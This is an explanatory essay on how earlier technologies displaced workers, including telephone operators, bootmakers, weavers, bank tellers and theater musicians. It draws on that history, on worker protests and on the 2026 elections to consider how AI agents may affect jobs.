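Operators in the cities that changed over were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, so roughly a third fewer stayed than would have otherwise. Those over 25 suffered most. They were about 7 points less likely to have any job, which means that more than half of the older women who lost operator jobs were not working at all. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the changeover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

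These averages understate the harm to women who wanted to stay. Most operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry, so the switch to dial service affected them little. But a minority meant to make a career of the job, and few other jobs open to women offered one. A government survey published in 1933 found that of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

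### The bootmakers who stayed

In the late 1850s, English manufacturers began using sewing machines strong enough for boot leather. Workers using them could produce more than four times as much as hand workers, according to Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter. It puts the number of English bootmakers at about 220,000 in 1851 and 213,000 in 1911.

*Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024) shows large changes that are not visible in the totals. Over those sixty years, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs requiring different skills replaced them. Artisan jobs declined in every English county, but nearly half of the new jobs appeared in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, so a bootmaker's son in Devon could not count on finding one near home.

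Earlier researchers missed this because they used the census's own categories. After the 1851 census, clerks sorted several hundred thousand different descriptions of people's work into about 800 industries. They counted both a man who made whole boots by hand and a man who riveted soles in a factory as "bootmakers". *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (Vipond, 2022) explains how Vipond used the original descriptions to separate about 15,000 kinds of work. In bootmaking, the number of binders, who sewed the upper parts of boots by hand, dropped sharply as sewing machinists appeared.

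Job counts like these don't show what happened to the workers. If a town had 100 binders in one census and 40 in the next, 60 might have lost their work, or 60 might have retired without being replaced. To distinguish these possibilities, Vipond linked individuals' records from one census to the next. Such links can confuse people who share a name, but the British census recorded birthplaces in detail, which makes them easier to tell apart. Her results also held when she changed the linking rules.

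She found that machines rarely displaced bootmakers who were already in the trade, particularly men. Most of the decline happened because young men stopped becoming artisans. The machines spread slowly, and enough customers still wanted the old work to employ the men who already knew how to do it.

This is good evidence that most of these men kept their occupation, but weaker evidence that they kept their income, because the census did not record pay. A man who called himself a bootmaker in both 1861 and 1881 may have earned much less the second time, as happened to many hand-loom weavers. How much the young men lost is also uncertain, because it depends on what they did instead and whether they had to move to do it.

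### How fast can a trade shrink without dismissals?

The bootmakers and the operators differed in sex, country and century, so two cases cannot prove that speed made the difference. But simple arithmetic shows why it should matter. Suppose nobody enters a trade and 3 percent of the remaining workers leave each year because they retire, die or change jobs. After t years the share still in the trade is 0.97^t, so half have gone after

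ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.97 ≈ 23 years.

The answer depends somewhat on the workers' ages. If everyone works for 33 years and workers are spread evenly across career stages, about 3 percent of the original workforce retires each year, and half have retired after about 17 years. Either way, a trade with this leaving rate takes roughly two decades to halve without forcing anyone out.

Artisan bootmaking declined more slowly, losing about two-thirds of its jobs over sixty years, an average of 1.8 percent a year. If 3 percent of the artisans left each year through ordinary turnover, the trade could have replaced two of every five who left and still shrunk at that rate. The decline was surely faster in some decades than in others, but the average was well below what turnover of 3 percent could have absorbed.

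If the same trade had to halve in five years, it would have to shrink by about 13 percent a year. Of 100,000 workers, only about 14,000 would leave in the ordinary way, so another 36,000 would have to go early, even if nobody entered the trade. Barnett's machines took five to twelve years to reach full use, long enough for 14 to 31 percent of the workers to leave at the ordinary rate. Any cut beyond that would have had to fall on incumbents.

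A trade with high turnover can shrink much faster. If 40 percent of operators left each year and the exchange hired nobody, only 22 percent would remain after three years. AT&T expected to need about that share in a large city after automation. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, so in theory the company could have made the whole cut without dismissing anybody.

Two things made it harder for AT&T to avoid layoffs through turnover. First, a manual switchboard needed its full staff until the minute of the changeover, so AT&T could not reduce the number of operators in advance unless it found temporary replacements. Second, some operators were much more likely to leave than others, which an average leaving rate does not show. Suppose 30 of an exchange's 100 operators want to stay for good and the other 70 come and go. If the new system needs only 20 operators, at least 10 of the 30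 will lose their jobs, however quickly the others leave.

The speed of the local changeover matters a great deal to workers already in the job. Automatic telephone switching spread slowly enough across the country that the number of operators fell largely because fewer young women were recruited, but that was little help to a 35-year-old operator in a town that switched overnight. She could look for a manual exchange elsewhere, and operators in converted cities did move away somewhat more often than others, especially the older ones.

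Slow change protects existing workers less if newcomers keep arriving, as they did in hand-loom weaving and bottle blowing, but young men stayed out of bootmaking. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the slow pace had been very important for the older bootmakers, and that a similarly gentle adjustment may be much harder if AI moves faster. Where employers change slowly, recruitment may fall years before anyone is dismissed, so forecasters should track how many people enter an occupation as well as how many lose their jobs.

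## What new work appeared, and who got it?

Young women who could no longer become telephone operators mostly found jobs in offices and restaurants that were already hiring. Over longer periods, copying a skill has also created new work running the machines, doing related tasks that grew because the copied one became cheap, and selling things that nobody sold before. In the United States this new work has been plentiful, but it often went to people other than those who had lost the old work, and it could take decades to pay well.

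### Learning to run the power loom

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that during the nineteenth century power looms removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weaving jobs grew because people bought much more cloth once it was cheaper. He wrote in Slate (2013) that the number of textile jobs quadrupled.

The looms gave weavers other work, such as keeping several machines running at once. According to *Technology Isn't a Job Killer* (Jacoby 2015), a review of Bessen's book on the subject, weavers learned this on the job and worked out their own methods. But factory wages stayed flat for decades, and weavers' wages rose relative to other workers' only in the late nineteenth century. Bessen thinks they could not rise until skills and training became standard across the industry.

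Suppose a weaver learns to run four looms of a kind that only her mill uses. She is worth more to her employer than a beginner, but no other mill will pay extra for her, so her employer doesn't have to either. Once all the mills use similar looms, they have to bid against each other for her. Bessen saw the same problem in 2015 among graphic designers, who had to move from print to websites and then to phones. The top tenth taught themselves the new skills and earned six-figure salaries, while the median designer's pay had stagnated for 30 years.

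The evidence that weavers' pay rose late is stronger than the evidence for why it did. Mill wages could also have risen because other industries began competing for workers, or because workers gained bargaining power. Whatever the cause, a woman who entered a mill early might have spent most of her working life on flat pay. The hand-loom weavers did worse, since British mills preferred to hire women and children. Linotype operators, nearly all of whom were already printers, were unusual in getting both the new jobs and higher pay within a few years.

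### Bank tellers after the cash machine

American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and taking deposits. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks competed by opening more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The remaining tellers spent more of their time getting to know customers and selling them financial products. Bessen argues from this case that automating tasks need not eliminate jobs, since the total number of tellers did not fall as the machines spread.

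His two figures do not fully explain why. Multiplying them gives

(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93,

so urban branches would have employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. Keeping every job would have taken 54 percent more branches. Other things must have helped, perhaps branches outside the cities. Banks also had another reason to expand, because Congress passed a law in 1994 that let them open branches across state lines.

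Teller employment kept rising for a while. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table of official survey data, shows 274,000 full-time tellers in 2000 and 342,000 in 2007. According to Keil and Ongena's *The demise of branch banking* (2024), the number of branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009, and banks closed them at an unprecedented rate over the next decade. *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, an article by the recruitment company eSkill, cites a Federal Reserve figure of a 19 percent fall between 2014 and 2024.

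The United States had about 527,000 tellers in 2002, including part-timers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 in 2025, more than a third fewer, and projects 294,500 for 2035. It attributes the decline to online banking, including depositing checks by phone, and to cash machines that can do more of a teller's work.

The cash machine and the banking app had opposite effects on teller jobs because the first made branches cheaper to run and the second made them less necessary. Tellers kept the tasks that a machine could not do, but those tasks depended on customers coming in. Anyone who studied tellers in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that automation had been good for the occupation. A forecaster needs to ask whether something else could remove the need for the remaining tasks, as well as whether a machine can do them.

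Neighboring tasks are the easiest new work for incumbents to reach, since a teller could start selling loans without changing employers. The decline in teller jobs has also been fairly gentle for incumbents. The Bureau expects banks to cut about 4,500 teller jobs a year while hiring 26,800 people a year to replace those who leave, so much of the loss should fall on people who would otherwise have become tellers. But the new duties did not make tellers well paid. The median teller earned $43,030 in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

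### Jobs that nobody had in 1940

In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. In 1910 they wrote "Inventor, aeroplane". By 1950 the Census Bureau had added "airplane designer" to its index of job titles because enough people were doing that work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses such additions to measure how much new work has appeared since 1940.

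People describe their jobs on census forms in their own words, and clerks use the index to assign each description to a broader occupation. When clerks keep seeing a title that matches nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and removed titles that merely reworded old ones. They did not count "software applications developer", for instance, because "software developer" was already there. The additions they kept include "artificial intelligence specialist" and "fingernail technician" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. A title enters the index only after many people already do the work, so these dates are later than when the work first appeared.

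By one estimate, about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs. The MIT News article *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows* gives a share of about 85 percent for health services, where an aging population has created demand for many kinds of care.

The 60 percent figure is an estimate because the Census Bureau does not publish the number of people with each detailed title. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation are new, the method assigns 5 percent of its workers to new work. This overstates new work if most people still hold the older titles. A follow-up paper, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), counted workers directly, using what they had written in confidential survey records. It found 18.3 percent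 of workers in titles added since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. The direct count is deliberately cautious because it required a closer match for new titles than for old ones, but the true share since 1940 may still be well below 60 percent.

Even a high share would not prove that new work kept pace with lost work. If an economy of 100 jobs shrank to 50 and 30 of those had new titles, new work would make up 60 percent of employment. The index cannot show how many kinds of work disappeared, because the Census Bureau does not systematically remove obsolete titles. American employment did grow enormously after 1940, but the new titles do not prove that growth or guarantee that it will continue.

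Autor and colleagues also tested which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of American patents with descriptions of what workers in each occupation do and what they produce. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing resembles the tasks of mail handlers, so they classed it as automation. They linked a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to the service beauticians sell and classed it as augmentation, meaning it could improve or extend that service. New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents, but automation patents did not predict them.

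To check that growing occupations were not simply attracting inventors, they traced later patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier. The results held, and also indicated that automation reduced employment in an occupation while augmentation raised it. Occupations with many automation patents usually have many augmentation patents too. But typesetters, whose trade had done so well after the linotype was introduced, were among the occupations with much more automation than augmentation between 1940 and 1980.

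The damage to employment from automation grew after 1980, while the benefit from augmentation did not. Autor and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because they could not measure the size of either effect precisely. It is still a reason to doubt that new work automatically appears in proportion to the work machines replace.

### The people who got the new jobs

Hardly anyone who worked in 1940 was still working in 2018, so most of the people in the new jobs were the children and grandchildren of that generation. The 2026 study followed some individuals over a shorter period by linking their 1940 and 1950 census records. Only 7.2 percent of those with old job titles in 1940 were in new work in 1950, compared with 19 percent of those already in new work in 1940. These figures don't measure what displaced workers did, because most of the people followed had not lost a job to a machine.

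New work went disproportionately to young, educated people living in cities. Workers under 30 were the most likely to have it, and those aged 55 to 64 the least. From 2011 to 2023, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. The older typesetters and telephone operators who suffered most from earlier machines would have been at a disadvantage in getting it.

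The kind of new work has also changed, and Autor told MIT News that "the real concern is for whom the new work has been created". In 1950, more than 40% of the people doing new work had production or clerical jobs, which paid around the middle of the range. By 2011–2023, more than 40% were professionals or managers, and new work for people without degrees had moved toward health and personal services, which typically pay less.

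Existing workers can benefit when new work appears where they live. During the Second World War, the American government financed large factories in places that had not been major manufacturing centers. By 1950 the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that got a factory than in comparable counties, though there had been no gap in 1940. People who worked in those counties before the war were about 0.4 points more likely to have moved into new work. These effects are small compared with the overall share of about 7 percent, but much of the gain seems to have gone to local people.

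New work also pays a little more than similar old work, though the difference may not last. Job titles added between 2000 and 2018 paid nearly 5 percent more than comparable jobs that existed by 1970, while titles added in the 1970s paid slightly less. This fits the idea that the extra pay reflects scarce knowledge that gradually spreads, although the newest jobs may simply be better.

NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes a finding by Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, who traced more than 6,000 technologies through patents and job advertisements. The share of jobs connected with a technology that require a college degree falls from 57 percent when the technology is new to 34 percent after 80 years. By the time new work opens up to people without degrees, much of the extra pay may be gone.

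### Losses at old firms and jobs at new ones

A displaced worker's next job may also have to come from a firm that does not exist yet. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that when computers spread, job losses appeared first at existing firms and new jobs built up later at younger ones. Both authors work at micro1, which supplies human experts to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work for people.

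Firms that hired their first employee in 1978 or later had 2.6 million employees in 1978 and 45.7 million in 1998, when they accounted for 42 percent of payroll jobs. Employment at firms already operating before 1978 fell from 67.7 million to 62 million over the same period. These totals are weak evidence about the effect of computers, since old firms close and new ones open in any economy.

Esposito and Zhang's better test compares 84 industries by their exposure, meaning how closely their workers' tasks matched automation patents. The table gives the difference in job growth between an industry with average exposure and one that is a standard deviation more exposed, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. Standard errors are in brackets.

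| Comparison | Firms operating before 1977 | Firms that entered later |
|---|---:|---:|
| By 1982, within the same broad sector | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) |
| By 1998, within the same broad sector | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) |
| By 1998, across all sectors | −17.90 (2.84) | −16.92 (5.79) |

The estimate of the early loss at existing firms is fairly precise, but 1982 was a year of deep recession, which may have hit the exposed industries harder for other reasons. The later gain at newer firms is much less certain, and Esposito and Zhang call their evidence for it "suggestive". With a standard error of 7.17, the data are consistent with anything from about 8 points fewer jobs to 20 points more.

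The last row matters more for displaced workers. Esposito and Zhang compared industries across the whole economy and found that newer firms in the exposed industries also added far fewer jobs than newer firms elsewhere. Automation may have pushed new jobs into other sectors, or the exposed industries, many of them in manufacturing, may have been declining anyway. Either way, workers who waited for new firms in their own industry to replace the lost jobs would probably have been disappointed.

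### What kept people in the new tasks

People got the new tasks partly because no machine could do them yet. A power loom could not learn to sell cloth, and a cash machine could not learn to arrange a loan. Automating a new task took engineers, money and often years, while a person could learn it in weeks or months.

The census evidence also leaves out new tasks that machines did from the start. Computers have always directed internet traffic, for example, so no job title records that work. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation probably creates new tasks for machines, which they cannot measure, so their data cannot show what share of all new tasks went to people.

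An AI agent that could learn new tasks from instructions and a few examples would remove much of the head start people have had on those tasks. It could discourage people from retraining even if it did not learn instantly. Suppose learning a new task costs a worker $20,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises her pay by $10,000 a year. Ignoring interest, she gains $80,000 if agents take over the task after ten years but loses $5,000 if they take it over after 18 months. Workers who expect to lose money will not train, even though there is work for them in the meantime.

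Esposito and Zhang built a model in which a sudden 50 percent gain in AI's efficiency, together with cheaper product development, cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. Hours recover after about three years as firms expand and launch new products. But they assume that people must review every task AI does and that each new product needs some hired labor to maintain it. These assumptions guarantee people part of the new work, so the recovery is not evidence of what would happen if AI agents could do the reviewing and maintenance themselves.

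Some of the new work is training AI. Esposito and Zhang cite a New York Times report that a single company pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each a day, to produce and assess training material. The better the contractors teach the models, the less need there may be for people to do the tasks they are teaching. Developers may still need experts for harder material, but then people who can do only the easier parts will keep losing work.

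In 2015 Bessen expected people to keep work that depended on reassurance and trust, such as calming an investor when markets fall or guiding a patient through a hard choice. AI models can now hold such conversations. People may still keep this work if clients want a human or the law requires one to take responsibility. AI agents may also be too expensive for some tasks while computing power is scarce. These protections depend on preferences, laws and prices, which can change without a new invention.

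## How did threatened workers and governments respond?

As machines and recordings copied their skills, workers petitioned Parliament, smashed equipment, went on strike and bought advertisements. They generally won the most when employers still needed them for future work, as American publishers needed printers to run the linotype. Workers without that leverage, like the stonecutters who tried to ban planing machines, sometimes delayed a technology but seldom secured lasting pay or work.

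| Group | Main demands | Source of power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton weavers, 1808–1811 | A legal minimum wage | Petitions, though few could vote | Parliament refused |
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Better pay, quality and apprenticeship rules, and in some places no new machines | Attacks on employers' property | Troops and a death penalty, while machines kept spreading |
| English farm laborers, 1830–1832 | Higher wages and no threshing machines | Riots and arson | Harsh sentences, but probably slower mechanization |
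| American theater musicians, 1927–1937 | The return of live orchestras | Strikes, advertising and boycotts | A few weeks' pay in some cities |
| American recording musicians, 1942–1944 | Royalties for a union fund | Refusal to make records | A fund for live concerts |
| Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 | Limits on AI and payment for digital copies | Strikes that stopped production | Rules on consent, disclosure and pay |

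### The weavers' petitions and the Luddites

Cotton weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage, but the House of Commons rejected a bill for one in 1808, and new petitions in 1811 also failed. Parliament then removed some of workers' existing protections. It repealed the old law that let magistrates set wages in 1813 and ended compulsory apprenticeship in 1814.

A minimum wage for hand-loom weavers would have been hard to sustain. By Allen's estimates, a higher price for hand-woven cloth made even slow power looms profitable, and better pay would have drawn more people into a crowded trade. But power looms still wove very little cloth in 1812, so a legal minimum could have given many weavers several better years if magistrates had enforced it.

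The Luddites began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Knitters had used these frames for about two centuries. The Luddites objected to low piece rates, to shoddy stockings cut from wide cloth and sewn up, and to the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, finds that the early Luddites usually broke frames to force employers to give way on pay and other matters, a tactic the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, so damaging an employer's property was one of the few ways to put pressure on him.

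In Lancashire and Yorkshire, Luddites also attacked machines that replaced skilled workers, such as power looms and the shearing frames that finished woollen cloth. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the troubled districts, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Despite the attacks, manufacturers installed thousands more power looms over the next few years.

### Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots?

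Threshing separates grain from its husk. English laborers did it by hand with a flail, and the work supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. From August 1830, laborers in Kent and then in much of England destroyed the machines, set fire to farm buildings and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in two years. Using a flail was hard work but took little training, so the laborers were defending their winter wages more than extra pay for skill.

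A bad harvest, news of revolution in France and anger about poor relief could also explain the riots. Mokyr and two co-authors argued in 2015 that other writers had greatly exaggerated how much workers' fear of machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested the link between machines and riots by using farm surveys and 549 newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 26.1 percent where they found a machine and 13.6 percent elsewhere.

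This gap alone does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided the machines, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew more often on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830 both kinds of parish had similar levels of unrest, which suggests that soil affected the riots through the machines, although there were few earlier riots to compare.

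By this method, each machine led to about 6.4 more riots, an implausibly large number when the average parish had 0.3. The likely reason is that the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records caught the same share of machines everywhere, the estimate would fall to

6.4 × 36 ÷ 320 ≈ 0.7 riots per machine.

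The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much each one contributed.

Laborers with other ways to support themselves seem to have rioted less. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where a displaced man could more easily find work. *Rage against the machines* (2018), Caprettini and Voth's earlier summary of the research, reports that the link was also weaker where poor relief was more generous. Caprettini and Voth call both findings suggestive.

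### How long did the riots delay the machines?

The army put down the riots and judges passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. Even so, Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that many farmers stopped using their machines, some on their landlords' orders. The machines spread faster again after 1835, so the main delay may have lasted about five years. Some farmers remained cautious into the 1860s, and many at first threshed only wheat by machine and kept the flail for barley.

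The riots may not be the only reason the machines spread more slowly before 1835. Collins links the faster spread after that year to farms' growing need for labor, and from 1850 to the movement of workers off the land. In the early 1830s, so many men were looking for winter work that farmers had less reason to buy machines anyway. But Caprettini and Voth report that farmers in riot areas later avoided other new machines too, and that places farther from the riots produced more patents. This suggests the riots themselves had an effect, unless those areas differed in some other way.

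Farmers also had a financial reason to keep laborers employed. They paid local taxes that supported the poor of their parish, so a farmer who replaced his threshers might have to help feed them. After Parliament restricted relief outside the workhouse in 1834, employers often found it cheaper to keep a man on than to support his whole family inside it. Few modern employers bear the cost of a layoff so directly.

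### The campaign against "canned music"

American theater musicians first responded to sound films with strikes. In 1927, players in St. Louis won seven weeks' full pay, without having to play, from theaters already showing sound films, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010). Strikes in several other cities the next year did not stop the layoffs, because owners with sound equipment no longer needed an orchestra.

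The musicians' union then tried to win over audiences with newspaper, magazine and billboard advertisements, funded by a 2 percent levy on members that had raised $1.5 million by the end of 1928. One advertisement showed an iron man ripping the strings out of a harp. Audiences kept buying tickets despite the campaign, which cost $9 million in 2025 dollars according to Bunk's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music*.

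The union's New York branch wanted to go further. In 1929 its members drew up a plan to collect royalties on sound films for a musicians' relief fund. In 1936 the branch began picketing theaters without live music. In 1937 it asked the national union to consider banning recording, but the union's national leaders strongly opposed the idea, and the branch ended its campaign that July.

The union also represented the musicians who made the soundtracks, so it could have tried a recording ban much earlier. But Bunk reports that Hollywood's union musicians were not at all outraged by recorded music, which some of them were very well paid to make.

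### The recording ban and its fund

James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, called the recording ban that its leaders had opposed in 1937. Union musicians stopped making records in August 1942. The ban took time to work because the record companies had stockpiled recordings and could still record unaccompanied singers. Decca settled after about a year, but the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, held out until November 1944.

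The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on every new record they sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on expensive ones. The union shared the money among its local branches, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. A displaced theater pianist received money only if her branch hired her to play, and the branch could instead hire someone who had never worked in a theater.

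The fund was also small compared with the wages musicians had lost. Replacing 10,000 theater jobs at $60 a week would have cost about $31 million a year. If the average royalty was one cent, raising that much would have required sales of 3.1 billion records a year. American companies sold a few hundred million a year in the late 1940s, so the fund could have replaced perhaps a tenth of the lost wages. It came about fifteen years after most of the layoffs.

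In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into such funds if a union alone controlled them. After a second recording ban in 1948, an independent trustee took over the payments.

### What Hollywood writers and actors won

Strikes by writers and actors in 2023 stopped most American film and television production. Under the contract the writers won, a studio must tell a writer if it gives her AI-generated material, cannot require her to use AI, and cannot use an AI draft to reduce her credit.

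The actors' contract covers digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio needs the actor's consent to make and use one. If the replica performs scenes she would otherwise have acted in the same film, the studio must pay her for the days she would have worked. Video game performers won similar rules on consent and disclosure in 2025, after a strike of nearly a year.

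These rules work best when a studio copies an identifiable person. An actor who loses a part to a synthetic character that resembles nobody gets much less protection, since the studio mainly has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The writers' contract also left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The musicians' fund, by contrast, could pay even musicians who had never made a recording.

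### Voters, AI and jobs

Opposition to AI has grown faster than agreement about its effect on employment. *AI & Jobs*, by the advocacy group TechEquity, cites Quinnipiac polls in which the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. It also reviews 28 widely cited studies. Thirteen found that AI was causing or would cause significant job displacement, 13 found the outcome unclear, and two projected that new jobs would offset any losses.

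Backlash has sometimes come before large job losses. Griffin reports that in 1791 laborers in Wimbledon, then a rural parish near London, threatened a farmer who had just installed a threshing machine. Elsewhere, farmers used threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked the machines in 1830. The main waves of machine-breaking came during slumps and financial crises, so public anger is a poor measure for forecasters of how many jobs have already gone.

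Job losses became a theme of the November 2026 US elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a "newly prominent" issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

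Hashim (2026), in the Transformer newsletter's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. WilmerHale and Transformer could both be right, since a subject can come up in many campaigns and still change few votes.

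Polls on how much AI mattered to voters differ mainly because they asked different questions. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Someone who worries about losing her job to AI might name the economy in the first poll and still count AI as a major factor in the second. Both polls combined AI with data centers, so neither shows how many people voted out of fear for their jobs.

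Campaign results are also weak evidence about public opinion. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that groups favoring AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But by Gage's count, groups seeking tighter control of AI outspent the industry's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

Concern about AI displacing workers has so far led to few employment laws. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state on mass-layoff notices whether automation contributed. Both measures collect information about layoffs without restricting them.

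Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and going into debt to learn a skill that AI would then take over. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Mamo saw no strong policy answers yet. Mamo suggested training and possibly rules on AI-related layoffs, but acknowledged that it would be hard to enforce such rules or to tell when automation had caused a job loss. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill in early 2027, but expects it to address safety standards and the testing of powerful models.

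### Bottlenecks and votes

One explanation for these results is that workers change the outcome when they control something employers cannot do without. This fits the printers, the recording musicians and the Hollywood unions, as well as the failure of the theater strikes. But workers must also be willing to use that control, and the studio musicians of 1929 had little reason to. The experts AI developers pay to assess their models are in a similar position. They could refuse to teach the models, but they are paid to do it, and a developer can often hire someone else.

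The Swing rioters are harder to explain this way because they controlled nothing that farmers needed to run a threshing machine. Any delay they won came from the threat of violence, and perhaps from the cost of supporting unemployed men.

Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize political power instead. Manchester had no member of Parliament before 1832. When about 60,000 people gathered there in 1819 to demand political reform, cavalry charged the crowd and up to 18 people died. Industrial cities gained wider representation after 1832. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* links this change to the regulation of child labor in factories in 1833 and the repeal in the 1840s of import restrictions that had made food expensive.

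These reforms came too late to restore the hand-loom weavers' pay. The new voters were mostly middle-class men, and the reformed Parliament rejected another wage bill for the weavers in 1835. Representation probably helped later factory workers more than it helped the people whose skill had lost its value.

American voters in 2026 had much more power, and they used it most directly against the data centers that AI depends on for computing power. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity. Limits like these could slow job losses by making AI agents more expensive to run, though many people voted for them because of electricity bills and water use. Developers could still build in places that want the investment.

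## How does copying an AI agent differ from introducing a machine?

An AI agent needs computing power for every hour it works, so limits on data centers also limit the number of agents. In this respect an agent is more like a power loom, which cost money to build and run, than a recording, which a theater could play again for almost nothing. Unlike a loom, though, one agent can do many kinds of work, and its developer can improve every copy at once. Economists disagree about how far copies could push down pay, mainly because they disagree about whether some valuable work will remain that only people can do.

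### A loom, a recording and an agent

| | Power loom | Recording | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | A loom, space in a mill, power and part of a weaver's day | A disc or a reel of film | Computing power for as long as it runs |
| Time to deploy it | Months to build and install | Days, once a theater has sound equipment | Minutes if computers are available, years if somebody must build a data center |
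| Range of tasks | A few kinds of cloth | One performance | Much of the work people do on computers, with uneven quality |
| Learning a new task | Engineers redesign the loom | Musicians record again | Often from instructions and examples, otherwise by further training |
| Sharing what one copy learns | Weavers and engineers teach one another | Nothing to share | The developer can train the next model on it |
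| Rate of improvement | Speed doubled in about 20 years | Better sound within a few years | Length of software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months |

British manufacturers added about 86,000 power looms between 1820 and 1832, and somebody had to build each one, house it and supply it with power. A firm that already uses AI agents can start another hundred within minutes if its supplier has spare computers. If every computer is busy, the firm has to wait for new hardware. Agents could therefore spread in bursts, with long waits for construction in between.

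An agent can do many kinds of work, which makes it harder for the workers it displaces to find other jobs. When machines first made fruit jars, most of the displaced jar blowers moved to blowing other kinds of bottles. By contrast, a bookkeeper who retrains to draft contracts may find that the same agent drafts contracts too.

A skill that one agent learns on the job reaches the other copies only if the developer trains a new version of the model on records of the work, which many business customers do not allow. After that training, every copy can have the skill on the day of the update, while a weaver's tricks spread only as fast as weavers moved or taught each other. Mistakes spread the same way, so if a model gets a tax rule wrong, every copy may get it wrong, whereas a careless weaver spoiled only her own cloth.

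### How fast are agents improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which are in software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

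At that rate, the length of task a model can complete (its horizon) grows tenfold in a year. Power looms took about 20 years to double in speed, but speed and task length measure different things, since a loom that runs twice as fast just makes twice as much cloth, while doubling a model's horizon lets it finish jobs it used to fail at.

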